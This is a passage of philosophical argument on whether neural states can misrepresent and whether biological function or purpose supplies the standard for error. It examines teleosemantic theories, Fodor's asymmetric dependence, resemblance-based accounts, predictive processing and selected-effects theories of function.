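They grant that the frog fails when it snaps at a shadow, and that this failure depends on what its visual system is for, but they deny that the failure is a falsehood. A key that won't turn in the lock has also failed, but it isn't false. If neural states are like keys, the fourth premise supplies a standard for working properly, when the argument needs a standard for truth.

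Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Hutto and Myin have combined two requirements. The first, which is the only one that matters for the argument from error, is that a state with content can be true or false. The second is that it presents its object in a particular way, as when someone thinks of Venus as the morning star without realising that it is also the evening star. Mann and Pain accept that a teleological theory must meet the first requirement but argue that it needn't meet the second.

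According to Mann and Pain, the objection assumes that teleological theories produce content by adding a function to a correlation. They grant that this roughly describes the theories of Dretske and Karen Neander, but not Ruth Millikan's, which begins with a producer and a consumer that evolved to work together. In the frog, the visual system produces a signal and the tongue system responds by snapping. The snap succeeds only if there is a fly where the tongue goes. The signal is therefore supposed to occur when a fly is there, and the presence of the fly is its truth condition. When a shadow sets off the signal, the signal is false because there is no fly for the tongue to catch.

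This account also allows for a signal that is right by luck. Suppose the frog's visual system malfunctions and produces a signal just as a fly happens to arrive. The signal is true, and the frog gets its meal. The key example has no parallel to this. If a signal can be correct when its producer has malfunctioned, then its correctness is not just a matter of the producer working properly, and is much closer to truth than Hutto and Myin allow.

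Other critics say that truth conditions require more, but Mann and Pain complain that these critics seldom say what. John Haugeland is an exception. He imagines a species of bird that eats butterflies, some of them poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have evolved a detector for yellow that stops them attacking. A certain pattern of red and green stripes also sets off the detector, although butterflies with that pattern are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argues that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Biologists can count one bird as abnormal for its species, but they can't count the whole species as wrong, because responding to the stripes is part of how the detector normally works.

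Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland's extra requirement, a commitment to objects behaving consistently, might itself depend on functions. That is possible, but they don't show it. Millikan's theory seems to offer a better answer. The system that holds the bird back is there to keep it from being poisoned, so the signal is supposed to occur when the butterfly is poisonous. The signal is then false of every striped butterfly that is safe to eat, even though every bird in the species responds in the same way. Haugeland may still be right that the birds don't mistake the stripes for yellow, but a whole species can be wrong about which butterflies are poisonous.

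Part of the disagreement may be verbal, as Mann and Pain acknowledge. Hutto and Myin agree that the frog has the same evolved parts with the same functions, and they have their own term, "Ur-intentionality", for the way the frog's states are directed at flies. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) accuses them of a double standard. He argues that if they judged language as strictly as they judge simple minds, they would have to deny that anything has meaning.

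However, the fourth premise is too broad. A heart is for pumping blood and can fail to pump it, but a failing heart isn't inaccurate about anything. A purpose is therefore at most necessary for an accuracy condition, not sufficient. The purpose must also be of the right kind. In *Situated Neural Representations*, the relevant function is to track a target and guide behaviour with respect to it. For Mann and Pain, it is to carry a signal between a producer and a consumer. The premise should say that a state's purpose sets a standard of accuracy when the purpose is to correspond with something so that another system can act on it.

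### Whether the state represents at all

Even the amended premise may be too broad. In a working doorbell, the wire is supposed to carry current when and only when someone presses the button. If it carries current at other times, it is faulty, but we can explain the fault completely without saying that the wire has misrepresented the button. The wire has a purpose, its current corresponds with something, and the bell responds to that current, but it is unclear whether this makes the wire a representation.

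The philosopher William Ramsey thinks many of the so-called representations in neuroscience are no better than the wire. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he demands that a theory show what makes a state's role representational. Downey divides this "job-description challenge" into two conditions. The state must play a role we would recognise as representing before having any theory about it, and describing it that way must help to explain what the mechanism does. The second condition rules out saying that a stone rolls downhill because it wants to reach the bottom and believes rolling is the best way to get there, since this adds nothing to a physicist's account.

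Ramsey's main target is the receptor, a state whose job is to occur when and only when something else does. He argues that it works as "a reliable causal mediator or relay circuit", and that having this job doesn't make it a representation. Tonneau (2011) explains in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, that Ramsey thinks only the structured representations of computational theories deserve the name. An animal's hippocampal map of its surroundings is a more promising case than a receptor, because the animal could use the map in place of the terrain, for instance to work out a route it has never taken.

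Downey concludes that teleological theories can't meet the challenge, because they tell us what a state represents only after we have assumed that it represents something. This is a little unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates why a state has any content from why it has the content it does, and says a full teleological theory should answer both questions, although the debate has mostly been about the second. Millikan's producers and consumers are meant to help with the first. But the button and the bell were also designed to work together, with a signal passing between them. A follower of Millikan can accept that the current in the wire has a very simple truth condition, namely that someone is pressing the button, but anyone who finds that absurd has to say that representation requires more than a function.

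Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, suggests that some theories usually treated as rivals answer different questions, one about a state's role and the other about its content. If so, the argument from error assumes that neural states have the role of representations. It may show what must be true of neural representations if they exist, but it can't show that they exist. A neuroscientist who thinks face cells are only receptors could accept all five premises and still deny that a face cell's response to a socket is ever wrong.

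Wu (2026) raises a related challenge in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that five major frameworks, including the teleological one, can't explain how a physical system first came to represent anything. Wu accepts that natural selection can start without representations. But the teleological account also requires later processes to use the selected state in the right way. If that means using it as a representation, the explanation begins with a system that already represents, and explaining that system raises the same problem again.

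Wu recognises that every explanation leaves something unexplained, but some starting points are worse than others. Geneticists could explain inheritance and leave chemists to explain genes, but nobody could explain the first thing that replicated by taking genetic replication for granted. Wu thinks a teleological account of the first representation would similarly assume what it needs to explain, and sets two conditions for a better account. It must not presuppose representation in the system it starts from, and it must make the change to a representing system intelligible.

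A defender of purpose can try to meet both conditions by describing the use of a state without mentioning content. We can imagine an ancestor of the frog in which the firing of certain retinal cells happened to make the tongue shoot out. The tongue sometimes caught an insect, and descendants that inherited the connection left more offspring. After many generations, the connection exists because it caught food, and the firing has a purpose. On a history-based view of purpose, the first ancestor's firing had no purpose, so it couldn't have been a mistake. This explanation refers to cells, movements, food and offspring, but not to representations.

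Wu might answer that this explains only how a useful reflex evolved, and that calling the firing a representation needs a further argument. That may be true, but Ramsey raises the same challenge, and if it can be met, the presupposition problem seems to add no further difficulty. The argument from error also doesn't depend on knowing how representation began, because it concerns what has to be true of a state now for it to be wrong.

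### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that anyone who says neural activity misrepresents something should state what they assume the activity is for. This needs only the first three premises and the observation that researchers usually rely on purposes to judge error. If misrepresentation involves a standard, and recordings and lesions don't supply it, the researcher got it from another source and should name that source. This advice holds even if the standard belongs to the observer. It also holds if something other than purpose can set a standard, since a researcher who relied on that could state it instead.

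Baker and colleagues offer this advice in their preprint, but add that researchers who don't want to commit themselves to a purpose can describe their results in terms of correlations or causes. Those who do can start by inferring an animal's goals from its behaviour, then observe the errors it tends to make, and then look for neural states that explain both. The order matters because nobody can count an animal's errors without some idea of its goals. If one of Haugeland's birds spared a striped butterfly that was also poisonous, an observer who thought the birds were trying to avoid yellow would record an error, while one who thought they were trying to avoid poison would record a success.

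A stronger conclusion is that error itself requires purpose, so that no neural state could be wrong if nothing in the organism were for anything. This follows only if the standard belongs to the brain and only a purpose could set it, which is the fifth premise. The fourth premise, that a purpose can set the standard, isn't strictly necessary. If being wrong requires a standard that only a purpose could set, then being wrong requires a purpose, even if purposes can't set standards either. But in that case nothing in the brain would ever be wrong, and the fourth premise rules this out. Philosophers who think that error has some other source, such as a system's ability to detect its own mistakes, can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth.

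The five premises don't establish the strongest conclusion, that purpose fixes content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that explaining error and explaining content are not separate tasks, because a theory allows for error by giving states contents that are sometimes false. That seems right, but a purpose could rule out some contents without determining a single one, or it could determine content only together with something else. In a town map, for example, the mapmaker's purpose determines which town the map represents, while the layout of the ink determines where the map shows the bridge.

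Hutto and Myin's objection is most damaging here. They point out that natural selection does not depend on how we describe the things it acts on. If a frog's ancestors did well by snapping at flies, and the flies were also food, then they did equally well by snapping at food. The purpose of feeding the frog may be enough to make a snap at a shadow an error without settling whether the frog's neural activity represents a fly or food. To conclude that purpose fixes content, we would need the further premise that a state's function is specific enough to give it only one accuracy condition.

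## Attempts to define error without purpose

Suppose a walker at dusk jumps back from a coil of rope, which has caused a neural state, S, that snakes usually cause. Most people would say that S represents a snake and is wrong about the rope. According to the fifth premise of the argument from error to purpose, S can be wrong only if it has a purpose, because nothing else in nature sets a standard that it could fail to meet. Several theories of content would show that this premise is false if they worked.

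Attempts to define error without purpose share a sensible strategy of deriving error from content. If something determines that a neural state S means "there is a snake", then S is false whenever there is no snake, and we don't need to add that S was supposed to occur only with snakes. Such a theory must therefore explain why S means "there is a snake" and not "there is a snake or a rope" or "there is a snakelike image on the retina". It can't appeal to what S is for, and it can't appeal to other states that already have content, because the second appeal would make the explanation circular.

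### Privileged conditions

One way to exclude ropes is to count only the things that cause S in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Fodor in calling this a type 1 theory. Such a theory separates situations in which only the right things can cause S from those in which other things can too, and uses only the first kind to determine what S represents.

In Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a representation gets its meaning during a learning period. A teacher trains the learner until she can tell snakes from ropes, sticks and rubber toys, and then the training stops. If a rope sets off her internal state S the next day, S is false, because only snakes set it off during the training.

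Fodor points out that the rope would also have set off S if it had turned up a day earlier, since nothing about the learner changed overnight. So she seems to have learned to respond to snakes or ropes, which would make S true of the rope. Insisting that the teacher was trying to teach her about snakes would make the standard for error depend on the teacher's purpose, and on an intention that has content of its own.

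In *Covariance II*, Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only perfect learning counts, there may never have been a learning period. The theory also doesn't cover innate states, so an inborn snake detector could not be wrong about anything. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a comparison of Dretske and Fodor, likewise concludes that the appeal to learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible.

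Jesse Prinz's theory avoids Fodor's objection by making meaning depend on what actually happened during learning. As Artiga (2012) sets it out, a concept means snake if snakes covary with it as a matter of law and were also its "incipient cause", which is roughly what led the learner to form it. A rope that she might have met, but didn't, is irrelevant. However, every snake she learned from affected her through an image on the retina. That kind of image also covaries with the concept and helped to form it, so the theory needs a further reason why the concept means snake rather than the image. The theory also seems to give the wrong result for a child who learns about snakes from a rubber one, because her concept would mean rubber snake and she would be wrong whenever she applied it to a real snake.

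A theory of ideal conditions says, without appealing to history, that S means snake if only snakes would cause S in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the image on the retina would still cause S in those conditions, and a question about what kind of animal a cobra is might too. Even if only snakes caused S in good light, S could mean "snake in good light". It is also unclear why the causes of S in good light should determine what S means in poor light.

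Ideal conditions are also hard to define without appealing to purpose. The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so people can use the same tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Measuring either one works best when the other is steady, so we can't tell which conditions are ideal without knowing what the tube is for. Similarly, bright light is ideal for distinguishing snakes from ropes, but a detector of long, coiled things might work just as well at dusk. If we choose bright light because S is there to detect snakes, we are relying on S's purpose to define ideal conditions.

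Cummins argues that defining representation by what happens in ideal conditions is circular for a different reason. On the computational theories he considers, people recognise a snake by drawing on what they know about snakes. The ideal conditions would then have to include having the right knowledge and making the right inferences from it, but knowledge is itself a representational state. Fodor replies that we can pick out the mechanism without mentioning its meanings, as whatever reliably connects snakes with S. Cummins objects that this picks out the mechanism without explaining what it is. He compares it to defining caloric, the fluid that people once thought heat consisted of, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove.

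Boghossian argues in *Naturalizing Content* that background beliefs are a further problem. Someone who believes that there are no currawongs in Australia may see one and conclude that it is a magpie. A walker who had heard that the local snakes look exactly like rope might take a rope for a snake, even at noon. Almost any belief could lead to such a mistake in combination with others, so the ideal conditions would have to exclude an endless list of beliefs without mentioning what they are about.

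Boghossian makes the same objection to theories that define the ideal conditions by purpose. A mind can work as it should and still have an unlucky belief, so adding a purpose to a type 1 theory doesn't answer the objection. The objection is probably weaker for states early in the visual system, because beliefs may hardly affect them.

A statistical definition of error might seem safer because it doesn't require anyone to decide which conditions are ideal. In Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, a mental term for a natural kind means the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Suppose that a walker meets 10 snakes in her life, of which 9 cause the mental term S, and 200 coils of rope, of which 20 do. Ropes cause S more often in total, but S means snake because 90 per cent of snakes cause it and only 10 per cent of ropes do. The theory would exclude ropes anyway, since they aren't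 a natural kind. It therefore allows S to be wrong more often than it is right without specifying what S is for.

But the most efficient cause of a representation may not be what it is about. If vipers caused S every time and grass snakes caused it 8 times in 10, S would mean viper and would be wrong whenever a grass snake caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who has seldom seen a pig but always thinks of one when someone asks what animal goes "oink, oink". Her thought would then mean the question rather than pigs.

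A frequency theory also has an awkward implication for the wasp-eating animal with the reversed signal. When the signal fires fast, a wasp is on the right nine times in ten, so the theory would count the firing as correct nine times in ten, even though the animal moves left and goes hungry. A defender could consistently say that the signal is correct and the movement is the mistake, but the movement is a mistake only because the animal was trying to eat.

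### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory was an attempt to do without privileged conditions. A rope causes S because it looks like a snake, and S responds to that look. If the walker learned to recognise ropes, they would stop causing S, but snakes would still cause it. Fodor calls this relation asymmetric dependence. On his theory, S means snake if:

1. It is a law that snakes cause S.
2. If anything other than a snake causes S, its doing so depends on the fact that snakes cause S, and not the other way round.
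3. This dependence holds at the present time, and isn't just a fact about how S came about.

The third condition is there because someone might learn about snakes entirely by practising on ropes. Snakes would then cause S only because ropes once did, but we wouldn't want S to mean rope.

For the rope, the second condition amounts to two claims about what would happen if things were different:

- If snakes didn't cause S, ropes wouldn't cause it either. This has to be true.
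- If ropes didn't cause S, snakes wouldn't cause it either. This has to be false.

Philosophers often explain such claims by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In those terms, some world where only snakes cause S must be nearer to ours than any world where other things cause S and snakes don't.

If these claims hold, the theory gives the right answer about the rope without mentioning purposes. S means snake because its connection with ropes depends on its connection with snakes, so S is false when a rope causes it. Questions about cobras also cause S only because snakes do, so such questions aren't part of its content either.

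Cummins doubts that both claims come out as they should. Snakes cause S by producing a snaky look, which then causes S, and ropes cause S by producing the same look. There are three places to break these connections:

| What changes | Do snakes still cause S? | Do ropes still cause S? |
|---|---|---|
| The snaky look no longer causes S | No | No |
| Ropes no longer look snaky | Yes | No |
| Snakes no longer look snaky, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease | No | Yes |

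To make the first claim true, we have to break the connection between the look and S, because ropes would go on causing S if we only changed how snakes look. To make the second claim false, we have to change how ropes look. No single rule gives both results. In *Covariance II*, Cummins admits that a defender could state a separate rule for each claim, and that he has no decisive answer to this. But he finds it hard to believe that a pair of conditions adjusted to fit could make S mean snake.

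The third row of the table also suggests that S might represent the look itself. Suppose, unrealistically, that snakes affect S only through one kind of retinal image. If that image stopped causing S, snakes would stop causing S too. But if snakes changed their appearance, the image would still cause S. The connection with snakes depends asymmetrically on the connection with the image, so on Fodor's theory S represents the image. The rope produced an image of that kind, so S is true.

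Fodor replies that snakes don't cause S through any single image. A rustle, a track in the sand or a friend's shout can also make someone think of a snake, and with enough background knowledge almost anything can. If S meant the stimuli rather than snakes, it would have to mean an endless list of possible stimuli, and Fodor denies that a simple concept can mean that. This is a fair answer for thoughts about snakes, but it doesn't obviously help with a neuron that responds to only a few kinds of image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that having many routes creates another problem. If we break any one route, snakes can still cause S by the others, and if we disconnect snakes from all of these stimuli, each stimulus can still cause S. There may then be no basic connection on which all the others depend, in which case S would have no content.

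A more general worry is that the theory doesn't explain why the dependence should exist. S is a physical event in the brain, and an electrode could presumably cause it whether or not snakes could. If so, the second condition fails for almost every neural state. Even for ropes, we want to know why their ability to cause S should depend on snakes' ability to cause it. The natural answer is that S means snake and people mistake ropes for snakes, but this relies on the content of S, which the dependence was meant to explain.

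Purpose could explain error instead. Cummins imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse but has an internal state that shrews set off. Shrews set it off only because the tribe needs mice, but mice would set it off only because she practised on shrews, so the dependence runs both ways. Cummins thinks the state still means mouse, because the purpose of the training is to catch mice. Fodor can say that only present dependence counts, but Cummins finds that ad hoc, and it rules out the history that explains why we think Broomhilda is wrong about shrews.

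Boghossian argues that asymmetric dependence is really a type 1 theory. On his reading, S means whatever causes it in the nearest world where it has only one cause. What S means then depends on how we measure nearness, and we can't use meanings to measure it. His example is water and an imaginary substance that people mistake for it, but the argument also applies to the snake and the rope. Suppose a slight change to the nose would let people smell rope from far away, while recognising snakes infallibly would need a large change to the eyes. With a little rewiring to make S respond only to the smell, we would have a world where only ropes cause S. Physically, that world might be nearer to ours than one where only snakes do, and then S would mean rope. If we call the rewiring the bigger change because it would leave people without a snake alarm, we are measuring the distance between worlds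 by what S is for.

### Structural resemblance and the choice of target

A town map is wrong where its layout differs from the town's. Some philosophers think that neural states can represent in the same way, by sharing a structure with what they represent. To compare the two structures, we pair each part of the state with a part of the thing it represents. The state is accurate if, whenever two of its parts are related in a certain way, their counterparts are related in a corresponding way, and inaccurate wherever this fails. Error can then be a matter of degree, and an accurate state need not have been caused by the thing it fits.

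Resemblance is too easy to find. Suppose three neurons fire at 10, 20 and 30 spikes a second, and three rocks lie 1, 2 and 3 metres from an animal's burrow. If we pair them in order, the faster-firing neuron always goes with the more distant rock, so the neurons are an accurate map of the rocks. They are also an accurate map of the ages of three children, or of any three things of different sizes.

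Now suppose the second neuron fires at 30 and the third at 20. Under the original pairing, the map puts the second and third rocks in the wrong order. But if we pair the second neuron with the third rock, and the third neuron with the second rock, the map is correct again. As in the disjunction problem, we can remove an error by changing what the state is about.

*Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* (Poth, 2023) describes the usual response, which is to count only resemblances that help guide the agent's actions. A mouse's internal map corresponds to both a maze and three children's ages, but only its correspondence to the maze explains how the mouse finds food there. This narrows the choice, but it relies on the mouse's success. If the mouse runs straight to an empty corner, the map has guided its action just as smoothly, and we call the run a failure because the mouse was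 looking for food.

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Cummins makes explicit that explaining error takes something besides resemblance. He distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it fits because of its structure, from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. In the rope case, the target is the thing on the path and the content is a snake. Similarly, an accurate map of one town can be wrong when someone uses it in another. But Cummins holds that the target depends on the function of the mechanism that uses the representation, so his theory still needs purpose to explain error, even though it leaves purpose out of content.

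A representation's target might instead be whatever caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph resembles both equally, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Similarly, if a neural state S has a structure that fits snakes, and a rope caused it, then perhaps S is wrong about the rope without having a purpose. This is probably the most promising way to do without purpose here, but light and the image on the retina also helped to cause S, so we need a reason to choose the rope as the target. We also need to say which of the many resemblances gives S its content. And when someone hallucinates a snake on an empty path, there may be no suitable object for the state to be wrong about.

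The same problem arises for artificial neural networks, even though researchers can inspect everything in them. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a network matches an algorithm, roughly, if changing the network's internal states affects its output as changing the algorithm's variables would. Suppose the match is nearly perfect, but the network mislabels an input because it treats two inputs as the same when the algorithm distinguishes them. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs as being the same. But a second algorithm with this exception built in would match the network exactly, and by that comparison the network has made no error. To prefer the first algorithm, we have to assume that the network's purpose is to give the right labels.

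Pain and Mann (2024) explicitly combine resemblance with purpose in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*. According to predictive processing, the brain uses models of the world to predict its sensory input and reduces prediction error, the difference between prediction and input. Following Paweł Gładziejewski, Pain and Mann think that such a model can resemble the world in three respects. A model of snakes, for example, can match how likely a snake is to produce certain sensations, how snakes interact with other things, and how common they are.

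The walker's model could be accurate in all three respects when she jumps back. Snakes look like that at dusk, they bite, and they may be common in the area. Her mistake is applying the snake part of the model to this object.

Pain and Mann explain mistakes of this sort by the content of the signals that pass between models. In their example, someone wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner, which turns out to be clothes on a chair. At first, the signals carry the false content that there is a sinister figure. When the person turns on the light, prediction errors lead the brain to a better hypothesis. On their account, these signals have content because the models that send and receive them carry out their selected functions better by using them.

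Pain and Mann also give the models a function, which is at least to minimise prediction error in the long run. They argue that this amounts to representing the world accurately, because it maximises the mutual information between model and world. The reversed signal gives some reason to doubt this, since it still carries a full bit of information even though it sends the hand to the wrong side every time. They could answer that the hand would keep closing on nothing, producing prediction errors until the model changed. That seems right if the brain predicts what the hand will feel, but then explaining the error requires the consequences of acting as well as mutual information. Purpose also helps to determine what a model is about. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, learning selects an accurate model of the lever because the model helps the rat to get the food.

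### Errors that the system can detect

Mark Bickhard requires that an organism be able to discover its own errors. He thinks that representing a snake involves anticipating how interactions with it would go. If the walker prods the thing on the path and it doesn't move, her anticipation has failed, and the failure affects her internal state whether or not an observer notices it.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya turn this idea into a small simulated circuit. They define salt, their example, by patterns of elements that go together, such as looking and white, or tasting and salty. A pattern applies when half of its elements are present. The circuit should infer salt when at least one pattern is complete, no pattern is half complete, and nothing unexpected is present. It has one kind of error unit for missing elements and another for elements that shouldn't be there. If something white turns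 out not to taste salty, an error unit activates and helps switch off the salt unit.

We can describe the rope in the same way. One pattern for snakes pairs looking with a long, curved shape, and another pairs prodding with movement. At dusk, the walker looks at the rope and sees a long, curved shape, which completes the first pattern and activates S. When the walker prods the rope, the second pattern applies but the rope doesn't move, so an error unit fires and S switches off.

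An advantage of this proposal is that S covers properties the walker hasn't yet observed, as well as the snaky look. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya contrast this with a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. They argue that if the network has only learned to detect wrinkles, it has made no mistake from its own point of view, since the wrinkles are there.

But a mismatch isn't necessarily an error in S. Suppose the thing on the path is a snake that is too cold to move. When the walker prods it, the same error unit fires and S switches off, although S was correct. The mismatch shows that S, the sense of touch and the expectation that snakes move are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. The fact that S switches off doesn't show this either, because it only identifies the state the circuit revises, and here the circuit revises the wrong one.

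A mismatch does not always indicate a mistake. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest that, when someone is curing meat, an error unit could signal that salt is missing, so that she fetches some. Her kitchen lacks salt, but she needn't have a false belief about it. Predictive processing explains action in a similar way. The rat's brain predicts the sensations of pressing the lever before the rat presses it, and the rat removes the mismatch by pressing. Pain and Mann say that the prediction misrepresents the lever at first, but it also directs the rat to press it, and as an instruction it isn't mistaken. Whether we should call a mismatch a false representation or an unmet need seems to depend on what the system is doing, and so on its goals.

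Errors that nobody ever detects are another difficulty. The walker may take a detour round the rope and never learn what it was. Someone who picks up a snake, taking it for a rope, may die before she can correct the mistake. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require only that the system could discover its mistake in principle. But if "in principle" allows for better light, more time and better instruments, we need to know which conditions count, so the account again depends on privileged conditions. If it allows only for tests that the system can carry out, then a robotic snake that passed all of them would count as a snake for S.

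Boghossian has a related objection to causal theories. He imagines a substance that differs from water only in ways that would show up inside a black hole. The substance wouldn't be water, and anyone who called it water would be wrong, even though no human could survive inside the black hole to find out.

The best reply for Bickhard's side is that error depends on what is anticipated, not on whether anyone checks. If part of S's content is that the thing would move when prodded, then S is false of the rope as soon as it occurs, even if the walker never touches it. This deals with undetected errors quite well, but it doesn't explain what makes part of S an anticipation of movement. It isn't enough that S prepares the brain for movement and sometimes no movement follows, because dark clouds are sometimes not followed by rain, and that doesn't make the clouds mistaken. Bickhard's own answer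 is that anticipations help an organism keep itself in existence, which amounts to giving them a function that contributes to a goal.

### What is left of the fifth premise

The most natural versions of several rival accounts also rely on purpose. We need to know what S is for to say which conditions are ideal. We need a target to say which resemblance matters, and a goal to tell an error from any other mismatch. What counts as the learning period depends on what the teacher was trying to teach, unless we follow Prinz and rely only on what actually caused the learning.

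Prinz's theory, frequency theories, Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, and the view that resemblance fixes the content and causes fix the target do not appeal to purpose, and nobody has shown that theories of these kinds must. They remain possible, but each either has trouble explaining why S is about the snake and not its image, or gets this right only by adding a restriction that needs defending. Fodor's theory also doesn't explain the dependence it relies on. The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects the premise in a different way, by treating accuracy as a standard that doesn't derive from biological function.

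The more defensible premise, then, is that purpose explains the standard of error better than its rivals do. The claim that nothing else could set such a standard is too strong. Even the weaker premise isn't secure yet, because theories of purpose also have trouble separating snakes from their appearance. An animal that avoided everything that looked like a snake would also have avoided snakes, so anyone who thinks that S has a purpose still has to explain why that purpose concerns snakes and not the way they look.

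## Selection, learning and goals as sources of purpose

If a purpose makes the neural response to a rope an error, purposes must exist in nature. Purposes in the brain can't come from anyone's intentions, so they need another source.

Garson (2016) says in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a theory of function has to do three things. It should separate functions from lucky accidents, since a nose is for breathing even though it also holds up glasses. It should show how a function can explain why a part exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. And it should allow a part to have a function that it can't perform, as a broken arm does. The third requirement matters most to the argument from error, because a purpose can't serve as a standard for a state that could never fail to fulfil it.

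Some philosophers look for a part's function in its past. Others look at what the part does, or could do, for the organism now.

### What natural selection favoured

The best-known historical definition of function is Karen Neander's. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), she argues that biology needs a notion of function that allows for failure, and that only a historical notion meets this need. On her definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the function of a part is to do what earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, directly or through relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part.

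Suppose hearts in an ancestral population differed slightly in how well they pumped, and offspring inherited these differences. Animals whose hearts pumped better supplied their muscles with more oxygen and left more young, so the genes for such hearts became more common. Pumping therefore meets both conditions. All of these hearts also thumped, so thumping hearts became more common too. But an animal whose heart pumped silently would have done just as well, and one whose heart thumped without pumping would have died. Thumping spread only because it came with pumping, so it is not a function of the heart.

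If a heart stops, its ancestry stays the same, so it is still for pumping.

Robert Cummins objected to explaining why a part is present by citing its effects. He thought an animal has a heart because of its genes, whatever hearts have done in the past. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) replies that nothing has a single cause. The animal's genes produced its heart, but it has those genes partly because hearts kept its ancestors alive.

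The definition requires selection among alternatives, not just an effect that keeps a thing going. Larry Wright's earlier theory lacked this requirement. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out every scientist who tries to fix it, so the leak persists because of what it does. Wright's theory implies that the leak's function is to knock out scientists, but Neander's doesn't, because the leak was never selected over an alternative for doing so.

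### Recent selection

A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but they aren't for flying now. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. On their account, flippers are for swimming if penguins that swam better have recently left more offspring. This selection needn't change a trait, and may only remove harmful mutations as they arise.

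Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that biologists seldom know what recent selection has favoured. A mutation might make a bird's feathers worse for both flight and warmth. If the mutants die of cold in the nest, selection maintains the normal feathers for warmth rather than flight. Similarly, researchers studied the mouse gene Syk because they thought it was crucial to certain immune cells, but most mice without it died before birth or soon after, apparently because blood vessels need it too. Selection may maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels, even though it is also useful to the immune system.

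Schwartz proposes that a part has a function if natural selection favoured it for a certain effect, however long ago, and that effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. On this account, penguins' flippers are not for flying, because no penguin has recently benefited from flying. This seems the better version for neuroscience, because a researcher can observe whether some neural activity is useful to living animals but can rarely find out which variants it has recently outcompeted.

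### Learning and the retention of synapses

Natural selection is too slow to explain the purpose of a habit that an animal acquired last week, so many philosophers add learning as a source of purpose. Suppose a rat in a cage runs, jumps and presses a lever, and only pressing brings food. The rat soon presses more often and jumps less. It presses because pressing has brought food, so the purpose of pressing is to get food. A press therefore fails if the feeder is empty.

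Millikan treats each press as a copy of earlier ones, much as genes are copies of earlier genes. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that the rat has kept its disposition to press and lost others. The difference matters for the brain because synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce and only last for a longer or shorter time. Garson therefore extends the historical theory so that a trait's function is the activity that caused it to be reproduced or retained more successfully than others in a population.

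The main example is an experiment that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published in 1963. Most neurons in a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. When the experimenters deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye, most of these neurons came to respond only to the other eye within a few months. Uncovering the deprived eye didn't reverse the change. Disuse alone can't explain the loss, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that respond to both. The active synapses seem to have displaced the inactive ones. According to Garson, the surviving synapses are for carrying visual information, because carrying it caused them to outlast competing synapses.

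Some changes in the brain don't involve this sort of competition. If two neurons often fire together and their connection grows stronger, but no other connection loses out, Garson thinks no new function has arisen.

Critics object that differential retention is too common to create functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness isn't for withstanding the waves. Garson first answered that functions arise only in populations whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock's erosion makes no difference to the next. Neander replied that rocks in a pile grind one another down. Garson then added that each member must interact with many others, and critics offered rockfalls and rock tumblers as counterexamples. Garson later accepted that the rockfall example calls for a substantive revision of the theory, but pointed out that limiting functions to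 things that reproduce wouldn't remove the difficulty. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, but a crystal that doesn't split in two hasn't malfunctioned.

Millikan has another way to give functions to new things. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that colours an octopus's skin because it provided camouflage. When the mechanism produces a pattern that no octopus has had before, the pattern has the derived function of hiding this octopus against this background. Derived functions are the natural answer to the complaint, discussed in Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new traits. A mechanism that evolved to prune synapses could likewise pass a function on to the synapses it keeps. On either Garson's theory or Millikan's, the kitten's brain acquired new purposes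 within months.

### Goals and present contributions

Gualtiero Piccinini's goal-contribution theory bases functions on what parts do for organisms rather than on why the parts are there. *Situated Neural Representations* lists four goals of organisms: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. These are goals only in the minimal sense that pursuing them takes work and that a population whose members all failed at them would eventually die out. A part's function is its stable contribution to such goals. For example, the heart's function is to pump because pumping keeps animals alive.

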